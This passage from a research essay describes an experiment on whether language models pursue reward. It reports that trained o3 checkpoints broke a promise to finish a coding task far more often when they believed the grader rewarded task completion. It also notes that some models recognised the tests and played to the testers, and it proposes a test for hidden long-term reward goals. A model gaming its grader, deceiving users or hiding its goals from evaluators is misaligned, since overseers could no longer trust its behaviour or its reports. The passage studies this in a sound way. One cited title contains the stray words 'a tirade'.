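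*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most useful method for studying goals. The method tests whether models act on beliefs about the grader, the program that scores their outputs. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

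A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that the later model's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader wanted, but doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group together models that value the grader's approval for itself and models that use it to protect some other aim.

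Some researchers doubt that training usually makes reward a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. One view in the discussion around *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is that models carry over habits that were useful in training and pursue no particular goal. One participant replied that this is empirically wrong and that evidence against it is accumulating across models.

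The method could be adapted to test a goal's time span. One copy of the model would learn from documents that action X raises the score of the current run and action Y raises the scores of later runs, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If the model wants reward only in the current run, the first copy should choose X and the second should choose Y. If it also values later runs, each copy should switch to the other action once the documents describe a large enough gain in later scores, and the size of the gain at which it switches would give an estimate of $w$.

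A model that hides its concern for later runs would choose the current score in both conditions, just like a model without that concern. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. A switch toward later scores would therefore be informative, but a failure to switch would be reassuring only if the model couldn't tell it was being tested.
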